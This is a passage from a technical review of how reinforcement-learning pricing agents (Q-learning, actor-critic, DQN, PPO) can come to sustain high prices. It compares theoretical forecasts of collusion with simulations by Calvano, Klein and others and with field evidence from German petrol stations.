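For the running example of *g* = 1.8, the long-run forecast at very low ε is defection. Xu and Zhao found that at α = 0.005 and ε = 0.00001, agents eventually settled on defection even at *g* = 1.87, where defecting against a cooperator gives a payoff only 7% higher than cooperating. The agents took much longer to settle at high *g*. When defecting gains so little, trying it has much the same effect on the Q-values as trying an unprofitable price.

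The exploration rule still matters in this limit. The theorem assumes that every random move has a probability proportional to ε, however bad the move looks. Boltzmann agents rarely try actions with low Q-values, so they have particular difficulty leaving a high-price state in which competitive prices look bad. Xu and Zhao therefore exclude Boltzmann exploration, and they note that Dolgopolov found conditions under which this kind of exploration makes mutual cooperation stochastically stable.

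### Auctions, new entrants and full updating

Banchio and Skrzypacz found that Q-learning bidders compete in second-price auctions, where the winner pays the other bid, but keep bids low in first-price auctions, where the winner pays its own bid. According to Xu and Zhao, both formats lead to the same competitive outcome in the long run, but the first-price auction takes far longer to get there.

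Suppose two bidders value an item at 1 and both bid 0.2. Each wins half the time and earns 0.4 on average. If one randomly bids 0.9 in a second-price auction, it wins and earns 0.8, which encourages it to bid high. In a first-price auction, the same bid earns only 0.1 (computed here). This is the kind of unprofitable move that inflates Q-values and undoes earlier progress.

Xu and Zhao simulated mixtures of first-price and second-price auctions by varying the weight of the winner's own bid in the price. Even when bidders explored only their best responses, moving from a second-price to a first-price rule raised the convergence time from one exploration to more than 10,000. The increase was much steeper when bidders explored at random. Banchio and Skrzypacz had attributed the delay to the incentive to switch to nearby bids, but Xu and Zhao attribute most of it to random high bids.

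Sequential entry can speed up convergence to Nash prices. Lambin studied an incumbent that learns alone and stops exploring before a new seller arrives. Only the entrant then explores, and prices fall to the Nash level. This matches Xu and Zhao's simulations with one exploring seller, since the incumbent no longer pushes its own Q-values back up by trying unprofitable prices. Experiments that start both sellers together may therefore overstate how long high prices last in markets that firms enter one by one.

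Xu and Zhao prove that agents that update every action reach the Nash equilibrium from any starting Q-values, even without exploration. Suppose two such sellers kept returning to prices above the lowest. Whenever the rival charged the highest of these prices, some lower price would have earned more. As with defecting in the shared-pool game, the Q-value of the lower price must eventually overtake that of the higher one. First one seller and then the other abandons the higher price, and the argument repeats until both charge the lowest. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes had already shown that such agents could settle only at the Nash equilibrium, and the new proof also rules out endless cycles.

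When agents remember past play, their repeated game can have many equilibria, including some with high prices. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (2026) applies stochastic stability to agents that form beliefs about each other and respond almost optimally to those beliefs. In that setting, exploration selects among the outcomes that repeated play can sustain, so high prices can persist even in the long run.

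## Forecasting agents that remember past moves

Agents need memory to respond to a price cut, but the fluid approximation and most of the stochastic-stability results describe agents without it. Suppose Bob's program remembers the previous round, and cooperates after mutual cooperation but defects after Alice has exploited it. In the shared-pool game at *g* = 1.8, Alice gains 0.2 by defecting and loses 1.6 in the next round, and her Q-values can reflect that loss over time. Programs can therefore learn by trial and error to punish defection, and their high prices can meet Harrington's stricter definition of collusion as well as the looser one.

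Memory also makes forecasting harder. Two agents that remember one round have sixteen Q-values between them, and nobody has fully solved the equations for such a pair. As a shortcut, Meylahn and Schäfer compare how easily chance can move the agents out of cooperation with how easily it can move them out of defection.

### Sixteen strategies and three equilibria

A memory-one strategy for the prisoner's dilemma specifies a move after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, which gives 2⁴ = 16 strategies. Only three can be an equilibrium when both players use the same strategy: always defect, grim trigger, and win-stay lose-shift. Always defect is an equilibrium in every prisoner's dilemma, while the other two are equilibria only for some payoffs, discount factors and exploration rates.

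The table shows these three strategies and two others that often appear in simulations (C is cooperate, D is defect). The last column gives the share of rounds in which both players cooperate when both use that strategy and explore at ε = 0.1 (computed here).

| Strategy | After both cooperated | After only the other defected | After only the player defected | After both defected | Mutual cooperation |
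| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always defect | D | D | D | D | 0.25% |
| Grim trigger | C | D | D | D | 2.5% |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | C | D | D | C | 82% |
| Anti-grim trigger | D | D | D | C | 43% |
| Always cooperate | C | C | C | C | 90% |

A player using win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move if that move earned one of the two higher payoffs (3.8 or 3.6 at *g* = 1.8) and changes it otherwise. Suppose Alice and Bob both use this strategy and have been cooperating, and Alice defects by chance. She gets 3.8 and Bob gets 1.8. Bob's payoff was low, so he switches to defecting, while Alice's was high, so she keeps defecting. Both then get 2, which is also a low payoff, so both switch and cooperation resumes.

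Alice gains 0.2 in one round and loses 1.6 in the next, so a deliberate deviation leaves her worse off if δ is above 0.125 (this report's calculation, assuming no exploration). Bob also has a reason to carry out the punishment. If he cooperated while Alice was still defecting, he would get 1.8 instead of 2, and their moves would differ again, which would extend the punishment by a round.

Grim trigger recovers slowly from mistakes. With a one-round memory, it cooperates only if both players cooperated in the previous round. A single chance defection therefore ends cooperation until both players cooperate by chance in the same round, which happens about once in 400 rounds at ε = 0.1. Tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, is another of the sixteen strategies but not one of the equilibria. After one mistake, two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting against each other until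 another mistake breaks the pattern.

### Comparing the smallest Q-value gaps

Meylahn and Schäfer keep the learning rate α and the exploration rate ε constant, so the agents keep moving from one pair of strategies to another, and the forecast is the share of time they spend at each pair. They prove that if α is small enough, the agents keep returning to every pair in which each strategy is a best response to some strategy. At *g* = 1.8, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.85, however, the proof requires an α below a millionth by this report's calculation, far lower than any they simulate. It is still a conjecture that the time shares settle at unique values.

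The time random disturbances take to push a system out of a stable state depends on their size and on the height of the barrier around the state. Meylahn and Schäfer use only the barrier. An agent leaves an equilibrium only if the action with the higher Q-value changes for at least one of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. This is most likely for the outcome where the two actions' Q-values are closest, so Meylahn and Schäfer measure the barrier by this smallest gap. They forecast that cooperation will dominate if the smallest gap is larger when both agents play win-stay, lose-shift than when both always defect.

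The gaps for the shared-pool game are computed here from their formulas. Against a player who always defects, a move has no effect on later rounds, so the gap is the immediate gain from defecting, 2 − *g*, or 0.2 at *g* = 1.8.

Against win-stay, lose-shift, the smallest gap occurs when both players are due to cooperate. Defecting again gains 2 − *g*, but it also replaces cooperation with mutual defection in the next round. Allowing for exploration, that costs

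δ(1 − ε)[2(g − 1) − εg]

At δ = 0.85 and ε = 0.1, the loss is about 1.09. Subtracting the gain of 0.2 leaves a gap of 0.89, more than four times the gap for always defecting.

For win-stay, lose-shift to be an equilibrium, the future cost of defecting only has to exceed the immediate gain. For it to be more stable than always defecting in this game, the cost has to be more than twice the gain, which gives

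δ > 2(2 − g) / ((1 − ε)[2(g − 1) − εg])

For a general prisoner's dilemma with temptation payoff *T*, reward *R*, punishment *P* and sucker payoff *S*, Meylahn and Schäfer's boundary is

δ > 2(T + P − R − S) / ((1 − ε)[2(R − P) − ε(R + T − P − S)])

The table applies the boundary to the shared-pool game (computed here).

| g | Cooperation should dominate at ε = 0.1 if δ exceeds | At ε = 0.2 if δ exceeds |
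| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | no value below 1 | no value below 1 |
| 1.6 | 0.85 | no value below 1 |
| 1.7 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| 1.8 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| 1.9 | 0.14 | 0.18 |

In the running case of *g* = 1.8 and ε = 0.1, cooperation should dominate for δ above about 0.31. At δ = 0.85, it should dominate for *g* above about 1.60.

Memory does not always make cooperation more likely. Under the fluid approximation, memoryless agents with identical starting Q-values could sustain cooperation at ε = 0.1 whenever *g* was above about 1.1, however impatient they were. With a one-round memory, cooperation should dominate only when *g* is above about 1.56, even if the agents are almost perfectly patient (calculated for this report). The two forecasts use different approximations, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

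By the same measure, grim trigger is always less stable than always defecting. After a defection, a grim-trigger player keeps defecting and so gives up a small chance of restarting cooperation, which narrows the gap in value between defecting and cooperating. At *g* = 1.8 and ε = 0.1, the gap disappears once δ exceeds about 0.77, and grim trigger stops being an equilibrium (computed here). The agents in Meylahn and Schäfer's simulations hardly ever played grim trigger.

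### How well the boundary predicts simulations

Meylahn and Schäfer tested the boundary on 13,680 parameter combinations. They used 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2 for both α and ε, four values of δ from 0.55 to 0.85, and a fine grid of payoffs that includes the shared-pool game for *g* between 1.05 and 1.95. Each run lasted 200 million periods. The ten sets of starting Q-values included all zeros, all ones (the highest payoff on their scale) and the exact Q-values of the three equilibria.

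They counted a result as cooperative if the agents spent most of their time in cooperative pairs of strategies, considering only the five pairs in which both agents used the same strategy from the table above. On average, the agents spent between 77% and 90% of their time in these pairs, depending on α and ε. Three strategies counted as cooperative: always cooperate, win-stay-lose-shift and anti-grim trigger. Anti-grim trigger is a debatable choice, because two players who use it mostly alternate between cooperating together and defecting together.

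The measure of success was the macro F1 score. For each of the two possible forecasts, it combines precision (how often that forecast is right) with recall (the share of actual cases it catches), then averages the two results. A perfect forecaster scores 1, and one that always gives the same answer scores at most 0.5. The boundary scored between 0.91 and 0.92 for every combination of α and ε, which is high for a formula with no constants fitted to the simulations. Shifting the boundary in either direction generally lowered the score.

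The score depends heavily on what the forecaster predicts. When Meylahn and Schäfer looked at the agents' moves instead of their strategies, the boundary scored about 0.95 at predicting whether both agents would defect in most rounds, but only 0.6 to 0.7 at predicting whether both would cooperate in most rounds. Part of the reason is that even two agents that always play win-stay, lose-shift both cooperate in only 82% of rounds at ε = 0.1 and 67% at ε = 0.2 (computed here). When Meylahn and Schäfer required only half this share, the score rose to between 0.7 and 0.9.

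The other reason is that near the boundary, the agents often spend many rounds with one cooperating and the other defecting, and over time they share the two roles equally. At *g* = 1.8, the two players' payoffs in such a round total 5.6, halfway between mutual defection (4) and mutual cooperation (7.2). A regulator could therefore use the boundary to predict that agents will no longer defect most of the time, but it would be much less reliable for predicting that both will keep prices high.

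The forecast is less accurate for patient agents and for agents that learn and explore slowly. With α and ε both at 0.05, the score fell to 0.85. With both at 0.025, it fell to 0.82, and the boundary missed over a third of the cases of one type. Meylahn and Schäfer had excluded such settings from the main test because the agents' starting conditions often still affected the results after 200 million periods. A seller that changed its price every minute would take about 380 years to go through that many periods (computed here). A real seller is also unlikely to set a random price 10% of the time. For slower learners, starting Q-values may matter more than long-run stability.

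The boundary also leaves out the size and frequency of the disturbances. Suppose *g* = 1.8, α = 0.1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.85. If both agents play win-stay, lose-shift, a random defection by Bob lowers Alice's Q-value for cooperating by about 0.29, while the gap between her two Q-values is 0.89. If both always defect, one accidental round of mutual cooperation raises her Q-value for cooperating by about 0.17, nearly closing the gap of 0.20. But Bob defects at random about once in 20 rounds, while accidental mutual cooperation happens only once in 400 (computed here). A fuller theory would include α and account for both the size and frequency of each shock. It would also cover the many strategy pairs that agents pass through between equilibria.

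Barfuss and Meylahn also found earlier that noise can help cooperation. They studied the same game with agents that learn in batches, where smaller batches give noisier estimates. Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues note in *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (2026) that this noise roughly doubled the frequency of cooperative outcomes compared with the noise-free limit.

Bertrand and co-authors proved in *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) that two agents can learn win-stay, lose-shift even if both begin by always defecting. The proof assumes self-play, in which both agents share one Q-table and so make the same move whenever neither explores. If the starting Q-values are high enough, the value of defecting after mutual defection falls until both agents try cooperating. The value of defecting after mutual cooperation can then fall too. The agents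 never revise their values for rounds that follow differing moves, so they still defect in those rounds, which makes their strategy win-stay, lose-shift. Separate sellers do not share a Q-table. According to Bertrand and co-authors, Barfuss and Meylahn's simulations suggest that separate agents still cooperate most of the time but keep switching between strategies.

### What the agents observe

Real pricing programs may respond to much more than the last round's moves, and some choose from a continuous range of prices. In *Reinforcement Learning and Collusion*, Possnig (2024) studied actor-critic programs, which can handle continuous choices. The critic estimates the long-run value of each action in each state. The actor is the program's current policy, and it moves towards the critic's best-rated action in small steps that include some random noise and shrink over time.

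If the critic's estimates become accurate quickly enough, each policy moves towards the best response to the other program's current policy. Writing ρ for the list of actions that both programs take in each state, and B(ρ) for the best responses to them, the equation is

dρ/dt = B(ρ) − ρ

The rest points of this equation are Nash equilibria of the repeated game. Possnig proved that the programs settle on a stable equilibrium with positive probability and on an unstable one with probability zero. Exploration constantly changes both policies slightly, so an equilibrium can last only if the programs return to it after small disturbances.

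Possnig applied this to Cournot competition, in which two firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Collusion here means producing less. Whether the programs can learn to repeat the one-shot Nash equilibrium depends on how strongly each firm reacts to a small change in the other's output. The disturbance dies out if the reaction is smaller than the original change and grows if it is larger. Part of the reaction comes from ordinary competition. The rest comes from the effect of today's output on tomorrow's state, and this part depends on what the programs observe.

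Suppose first that the state records only whether the last price was above or below a fixed cutoff. The firms' output then affects the next state in the same way whatever the current state is. Possnig proved that the programs can then learn the Nash equilibrium whenever it is stable in the one-shot game.

Now suppose there are two states, A and B, and a low price switches the state while a high price leaves it unchanged. If Bob happens to produce slightly more in A than in B, A becomes the worse state for Alice. Producing more lowers the price and makes a switch more likely, so her best response is to produce more in A to leave it, and less in B to stay there. Bob's best response changes in the same way, so the small difference between the states can grow.

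For a broad family of markets, Possnig showed that this kind of state can make the Nash equilibrium unstable if the firms are patient enough. There is then another equilibrium in which both firms produce little in one state and a lot in the other, so high output works as a punishment for low prices. Programs can learn this equilibrium if it meets a further stability condition. If the programs instead see only whether the last price was high or low, the only symmetric equilibrium in these markets is to repeat the one-shot Nash equilibrium. A forecaster who knows the market and the learning rule but not the state variable could therefore be wrong about whether the programs will collude.

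Possnig's theorems are limited as forecasts because a positive probability may be very small and the programs may cycle instead of settling. The results still suggest that regulators could influence prices by restricting the data that programs use. *Monitoring, Market Primitives, and the Stability of Algorithmic Collusion* (Possnig, 2026) applies the same approach to Bertrand competition and evaluates this policy and one that would impose competition among software vendors.

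### When almost any outcome can last

Longer memories support many more equilibria. Under the folk theorem of repeated games, sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any combination of average payoffs that the game can produce, provided each player gets more than the minimum the others could force on it. In the shared-pool game, a player can always get at least 2 by defecting. At *g* = 1.8, patient players could therefore both earn the same average payoff anywhere above 2 and up to 3.6, which covers every normalised profit gain Δ from just above 0 to 1. Their payoffs could also be unequal, with Alice averaging almost 3.78 while Bob gets barely more than 2 (computed here).

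*The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this theorem for learning agents that remember a fixed number of past rounds and whose learning rates shrink as they gain experience. If the agents are patient enough and remember enough rounds, a strict equilibrium can come arbitrarily close to any combination of payoffs that the folk theorem allows. In a strict equilibrium, any deviation makes a player worse off. If the agents start with Q-values close enough to those of this equilibrium, and their learning steps are small enough, they are very likely to keep playing it forever. The paper also gives results of this kind for a family of learning rules that includes the replicator equation.

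A list of possible long-run outcomes is therefore nearly useless as a forecast, because it includes competition, monopoly and almost everything in between. Equilibrium analysis without learning has the same problem, and the theorem shows that adding learning isn't enough to solve it. But the theorem shows only that agents stay near an equilibrium if they start there. Agents whose Q-values start that close to a collusive equilibrium have, in effect, already learned to collude. Two programs whose Q-values start at zero or at random may be far from most of these equilibria, and Askenazi-Golan and colleagues left open how large the basins of attraction are.

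A useful forecast therefore has to give the probability of each outcome. These probabilities depend on where the agents start, how they learn and which disturbances they face.

### How learning still selects an outcome

Martucci and colleagues calculated basins of attraction for a simple game with memory. Their agents play the prisoner's dilemma and observe only whether both players cooperated in the previous round. This rules out win-stay, lose-shift, so the only possible equilibria are grim trigger and always defect. Each agent keeps its strategy fixed during a long batch of rounds while it estimates the Q-values of the best response. Between batches, it moves its own Q-values part of the way towards these estimates.

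If agents jump to the best response and both equilibria exist, a quarter of starting pairs lead to grim trigger, whatever the payoffs. If they adjust gradually, the share can be anywhere between 1/16 and 3/4. The equilibria are the same in both cases, so a forecaster who looked only at them would miss this difference.

The share changes because, when agents learn gradually, the equilibrium they reach depends on which of them switches strategy first. Suppose Alice starts with always defect and Bob with grim trigger. Alice's best response is to switch to grim trigger, and Bob's is to switch to always defect. The agent with more to gain from switching usually moves faster. At *g* = 1.8, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.5, switching is worth about 1.04 to Alice after a round of mutual cooperation, but only 0.2 to Bob. In the limit of very slow learning, about 90% of such starts lead to grim trigger, compared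 with 50% when the agents jump (computed here from Martucci and colleagues' formula).

With other payoffs, gradual learning can favour defection instead. A large basin for grim trigger also does not guarantee high prices. If the agents keep exploring at ε = 0.1, two grim-trigger players both cooperate in only 2.5% of rounds, as the earlier table shows. The forecaster therefore has to combine the chance of reaching an equilibrium with how the agents behave there.

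Persistent noise can select an outcome even if the starting point no longer matters. Meylahn and Schäfer's boundary and *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* both rely on this. In that paper's model, agents test their beliefs about each other and sometimes explore even when the beliefs pass. An agent that expects a low payoff explores more. The worst-off agent is therefore the most likely to disrupt the current outcome, and in the long run the process favours approximate equilibria in which the worst-off agent does as well as possible. Longer memories never reduce this minimum payoff and may increase it. In Cournot competition, if firms are patient, remember enough and monitor each other accurately enough, every stochastically stable outcome gives each firm more than the one-shot Nash profit.

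The result gives a much more specific forecast than the folk theorem, but it depends on the assumed link between payoffs and exploration. An ε-greedy agent explores equally often whether it is doing well or badly. For such agents, Meylahn and Schäfer's boundary predicts that defection dominates in the shared-pool game when *g* is low. The model's exploration rule would favour mutual cooperation in the same game if the agents had enough patience and memory, because that outcome gives the worse-off player the highest payoff.

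Once sellers stop exploring, the prices they settle on can depend on early luck. *Learning to Charge More* gives two conditions under which sellers that remember the last round's prices keep charging a high price forever. First, when exploration ends, each seller must rate the high price best, both after the prices it has just seen and after a round in which everyone charged the high price. Second, its Q-value for any other price after such a round must not exceed the value of charging the high price forever. Sellers that have never tried undercutting can meet both conditions.

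The sellers' Q-tables may contain different plans for responding to a price cut. The sellers might keep charging the high price, return to the competitive price permanently, or return to it and then raise prices step by step. As long as nobody cuts the price, all three plans produce the same constant high price. An investigator would have to inspect the Q-tables or force a price cut to learn whether the sellers would punish one.

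The same proof applies to the competitive price, provided it yields a positive profit. Two identical pairs of programs can therefore lock in different prices if they happen to try different prices early on. A forecaster who cannot observe this experimentation can only estimate the probability of each outcome. *Learning to Charge More* proves a lower bound on the probability of locking in a high price when all Q-values start at zero. The bound includes only runs in which every seller charges that price throughout the experimentation phase, so with two sellers and fifteen prices it cannot exceed about 1 in 50,000 (computed here), and the true probability could be far higher.

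## Comparing forecasts with pricing simulations and real markets

Researchers ran most of the well-known pricing simulations before anyone had equations that could have forecast the results, and nearly all of them use more than two prices. So researchers have rarely made a forecast and then tested it. More often, the equations explain a result afterwards or don't apply to it.

### The experiment that started the debate

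Calvano and colleagues simulated two sellers of similar but not identical products, so the cheaper product attracts more buyers without taking the whole market. Some people buy neither. Each unit costs 1 to make, the one-shot Nash price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price is about 1.93. The sellers choose simultaneously from fifteen evenly spaced prices between 1.43 and 1.97, and each remembers both prices from the previous period.

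Both sellers use ε-greedy Q-learning with a discount factor δ of 0.95. They start by pricing entirely at random, then explore less over time. In the main setting, the learning rate α is 0.15 and the exploration rate ε halves about every 173,000 periods (computed here). There are 225 possible pairs of previous prices, and a session ends once neither seller has changed its preferred response to any of them for 100,000 periods. Sessions typically took between 400,000 and several million periods.

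Over 1,000 sessions in the main setting, the profit gain Δ averaged 0.85. In 28% of sessions both sellers settled on the same constant price, and in 37% they settled on two different constant prices. In the rest, prices followed a repeating cycle, usually of two periods.

To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one seller to cut its price for a single period and then let both programs react. Suppose both had been charging 1.78. In the next period, the rival lowers its price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54, whatever the size of the cut. The seller that made the cut also keeps its price low in that period instead of returning straight to 1.78. Both then raise their prices gradually, and in most cases they are back at 1.78 after five to seven periods. The cut lowers the discounted profits of the seller that made it by 3–4% on average, and more than 95% of cuts are unprofitable.

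They also simulated sellers that had no reason to punish or no ability to. When they lowered δ to 0.35, so that sellers cared little about future profits, Δ fell to 0.16. Sellers without memory reached a Δ only slightly above 0.12, the value they would get by charging the lowest listed price above the Nash price.

The equations did not predict any of this. Calvano and colleagues considered using averaged equations like those in the earlier sections but decided against it, because they knew of no such results for ε-greedy Q-learning. They also expected that any equations would have to be solved numerically, which would save little effort compared with running the programs. Grim trigger never appeared in their sessions, which fits later work by Meylahn and Schäfer, who compared Q-value gaps to show why agents that keep exploring rarely stay with that strategy.

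### Sellers that take turns

Klein (2018), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, simulated two sellers of identical goods who take turns setting prices. On its turn, each seller sees its rival's current price and picks one of seven prices between 0 and 1. Costs are zero and the monopoly price is 0.5. After 500,000 periods, 667 of 1,000 pairs had reached an equilibrium with profits above the competitive benchmark, and 241 of these earned the full monopoly profit. When Klein forced a price cut on those 241 pairs, prices spiralled downwards, then returned to the monopoly level a few periods later. The cut lowered the total profit of the seller that made it.

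In simulations described earlier, memoryless sellers failed to coordinate once they changed prices at different times. Klein's sellers can coordinate because each sees its rival's current price before responding.

With 25 prices instead of seven, almost no pairs reached an equilibrium, and most went through Edgeworth cycles. In each pair, the same seller always jumped back to a high price, which cost it money and let the other earn more. Average profits were still above the competitive benchmark.

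The economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole had identified both patterns in 1988 as equilibria of this alternating game. Their theory anticipated the kinds of behaviour Klein found, but it doesn't give the probability that learners will reach either pattern. The learning equations in the earlier sections assume simultaneous moves, so they provide no forecast for Klein's market.

Siegieda, in *Convergence to multiple price equilibria in algorithmic collusion*, reran the seven-price version and sorted the runs by outcome.

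| Outcome | Both see the rival's price | One seller sees nothing | One seller also remembers its own last price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both charge 1/6 | 0% | 74% | 0% |
| Both charge 1/3 | 42% | 16% | 41% |
| Both charge 1/2 (monopoly) | 25% | 8% | 51% |
| Both charge 2/3 | 3% | 1% | 3% |
| Price cycles | 30% | 0% | 5% |

Siegieda concludes that unequal memory stabilises collusion. Unequal memory made constant prices more common, but giving one seller no information also lowered the average price from about 0.42 to 0.23 (computed here from the group averages). The lowest listed price above cost, 1/6, earns each seller 0.069 per period, barely more than the competitive benchmark of 0.061.

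### Are the high prices strategic?

High prices can persist simply because both sellers stop experimenting before either learns to undercut. Abada and Lambin studied simulated energy markets in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?* (2023) and, according to den Boer and colleagues, think insufficient exploration is one cause of outcomes that look collusive. Lambin's *Less than Meets the Eye* (2023) attributes seeming collusion to the sellers experimenting simultaneously. Den Boer and colleagues add that the sellers need to train together for a very long time, and that the standard evidence of punishment is unreliable.

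Den Boer and colleagues forecast when collusion could begin in a version of Calvano's market with only the Nash and monopoly prices. While a rival is pricing mostly at random, its behaviour hardly depends on the last round, so rewarding or punishing it is pointless. They calculated that win-stay, lose-shift becomes an equilibrium once the exploration rate ε falls below 0.292, which happened at period 12,308 under their exploration schedule. In their simulations, almost no pairs played this strategy before then, and the pairs that settled on it did so by about period 40,000. The payoffs and the exploration schedule were enough to predict the earliest period in which collusion was possible, but not how many pairs would collude.

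Their objection to the forced price cut uses an example with two prices. Suppose Alice responds to Bob's price cuts with her own, but Bob ignores hers. After cutting his price, Bob keeps it low for one more round, and then both return to the high price. If an investigator forces Bob to cut his price, prices fall and recover, and Bob ends up worse off provided δ is above 0.27. This looks just like the pattern that Calvano and colleagues found. But Alice could undercut Bob forever without any response, so the two are not in equilibrium.

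According to Pai and colleagues, Epivent and Lambin found that Q-learners in the same market also respond to price increases as if to punish them. This pattern, too, is hard to explain as punishment, because a seller trying to protect a high price has no reason to punish a rival for charging more.

The best reply I could construct from the evidence would start with the original experiment's own controls, because memoryless sellers priced almost competitively.

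If fading exploration were enough to keep prices high, those sellers should have kept them high too. More exploration also tended to raise profits. With three sellers, Δ rose from 0.64 to about 0.75 when Calvano and colleagues made exploration last longer and lowered the learning rate, so insufficient exploration is unlikely to be the main cause. However, Calvano and colleagues note that the controls behaved differently in Waltman and Kaymak's 2008 simulations of Cournot competition, where short-sighted sellers without memory restricted output even more than the others did.

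Calvano and colleagues also ran a test that does not depend on forced price cuts, calculating each seller's best response to its rival's final strategy. In about half of the sessions, both sellers were playing a best response at the prices they had settled on, and Δ averaged 0.85 in those sessions. At prices that high, a seller could normally gain in the short run by undercutting, so if undercutting is not a best response, the rival's reaction must make it unprofitable. These sessions therefore seem to meet Harrington's definition of collusion, although the other half may not.

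The objection about joint training is harder to answer. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained sellers with new partners and switched off exploration, Δ fell from 0.85 to about 0.20. It then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time. Programs that firms train separately are therefore unlikely to collude immediately. In the published version of their critique, den Boer and colleagues conclude that Q-learning reaches collusive equilibria only on timescales irrelevant to the firms' objective. They also found that the first alternative pricing rule they tried outperformed Q-learning.

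### Updating one price or all of them

Banchio and Mantegazza attribute high prices among memoryless agents to unequal learning speeds, and this imbalance grows with the number of prices an agent can choose from. At ε = 0.1, an agent with two actions updates its preferred action 19 times as often as the other, while an agent with 100 prices updates its preferred price about 900 times as often as any other (computed here).

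The 100-price simulations by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, described earlier, are a good test of this mechanism because only the update rule changes between them. Sellers kept prices high when they updated their value estimate only for the price they had charged, and competed when they updated the estimates for every price.

Banchio and Mantegazza explained the result afterwards. For sellers that update their estimates for every price, their elimination argument rules out prices more than 6.5% above cost. Xu and Zhao later proved convergence for a class of such markets. For sellers that update only their estimate for the price they charged, the theory explains why prices can stay high but gives no formula for how high they will be when sellers choose among 100 prices.

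Den Boer and colleagues take the result as a sign that high prices can disappear when the programs become only slightly more intelligent. But ordinary sellers may lack the information to update every price.

### Neural networks, mixed programs and limited stock

A table of Q-values becomes impractical when a program observes many variables. A Deep Q-Network (DQN) replaces the table with a neural network, so learning about one price also changes the estimates for similar prices. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) instead trains a network that directly sets the probability of choosing each price.

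*Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Schiffer and Bichler, 2025) compares DQN and PPO with ordinary Q-learning in three markets: one with identical products, one in which sellers also had limited capacity, and one with the same kind of demand as Calvano's. Ordinary Q-learners tended to charge higher prices, and those with higher learning rates consistently earned more. DQN and PPO generally ended up closer to the Nash price. When matched against Q-learners that had already trained, DQN and PPO soon earned more. High prices were even less likely when DQN competed with PPO.

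Nobody had forecast these results from the learning equations, which do not cover neural networks. The theory of unequal learning speeds suggests one explanation for the DQN results. If a network updates its estimates for neighbouring prices together, the estimate for a slightly lower price is less likely to stay out of date. This is a conjecture, because a network can also generalise wrongly. It also does not explain the PPO results, since PPO need not estimate a Q-value for each price.

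Agents trained with deep learning do not always compete. *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi, 2025) simulates two airlines that each have a fixed number of seats to sell over 20 periods before departure. In theory, the deadline should prevent collusion. Neither airline can punish a price cut in the last period, so both should compete then. Because they will compete in the last period anyway, threatening to do so cannot deter a price cut in the period before, and the same argument applies back to the first period.

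The programs did not follow this reasoning. They first learned to price competitively, then gradually raised prices as training continued. Friedrich and colleagues' collusion index, which runs from 0 at the Nash equilibrium to 1 at monopoly, averaged 0.43 for PPO and 0.23 for DQN late in training. The DQN programs usually raised prices early in an episode and cut them near the end, so they had learned only that late price cuts go unpunished. Longer episodes increased collusion, and smaller inventories reduced it.

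The index values need careful interpretation because even programs that priced at random from the same list would have an average profit gain of roughly 0.5 (computed here), although their index would be lower because it penalises unequal profits. The gradual rise from competitive prices is better evidence of coordination than the final level. Evidence of punishment is weaker than in Calvano's market. When Friedrich and colleagues forced a DQN program to cut its price, the program broke even over the episode and its rival lost only 0.2% of its profit.

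The learning equations do not give a forecast here either, because they assume that the same game repeats indefinitely, whereas the airlines' situation changes with the number of seats and days left.

### German petrol stations

The main field evidence comes from *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), in which Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu studied German petrol stations from 2016 to 2019. They could not directly observe which stations used pricing software, so they inferred when a station had adopted it from changes in its pricing. They also corrected for other ways in which stations that adopt software may differ from the rest.

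Margins rose where adopting stations had local competitors. Citing the 2020 version of the study, Klein reports that margins rose by 28% on average when two competing stations had both adopted. Deng and colleagues cite a rise of 9% for the average station from the same version, and Friedrich and colleagues cite 38% from the 2024 version. The increase was gradual, which Klein considers consistent with programs that learn to coordinate.

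Higher margins could have other explanations. Klein's review describes a model by Brown and MacKay in which two firms reprice at different speeds. One becomes a leader and the other a follower, and both charge more without learning to collude. In a model by Harrington, a software vendor designs its pricing program knowing that its customers may compete with each other, and prices rise even if only one firm buys the program. Programs that ignore rivals can also overprice because they underestimate how many customers a higher price will drive away.

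Price data can rule out some learning processes. Calvano's simulated sellers needed at least 400,000 periods to settle. A station that changed its price ten times a day would take about 110 years to reach that number (computed here). The German stations therefore cannot have learned to collude by running that procedure from scratch on live customers. They could have used a faster method or trained their programs in a simulation first.

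The stations' learning rule cannot be identified from the price data. Assad and co-authors treat the software as a black box, and prices alone are not enough to work out how a program estimates the value of prices it did not charge. In the shared-pool game, the forecasts for an ε-greedy agent and a Boltzmann agent can be opposite even when both choose their lower-rated action equally often. To distinguish such rules in a real market, an investigator would need the program itself or its internal records. The rise in margins therefore does not confirm any particular equation, and the equations did not predict it.

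### From two prices to a real market

Reducing Calvano's market to its Nash and monopoly prices and applying the two-action formulas gives the wrong forecast, both with and without memory.

Den Boer and colleagues calculated payoffs for the monopoly and Nash prices that form a prisoner's dilemma: a seller earns 0.3679 by undercutting, 0.3375 when both charge the monopoly price, 0.2229 when both charge the Nash price and 0.1180 when undercut. For memoryless sellers with identical, favourable starting values and ε = 0.1, Banchio and Mantegazza's equations predict that both prefer the monopoly price about 98% of the time. For sellers that remember one round, Meylahn and Schäfer's boundary predicts that the Nash price dominates, because cooperation would require a δ above 1.56, which is impossible. Both predictions were computed for this report. Calvano's simulations with fifteen prices showed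 the opposite pattern, with memoryless sellers pricing almost competitively and sellers with memory keeping prices high.

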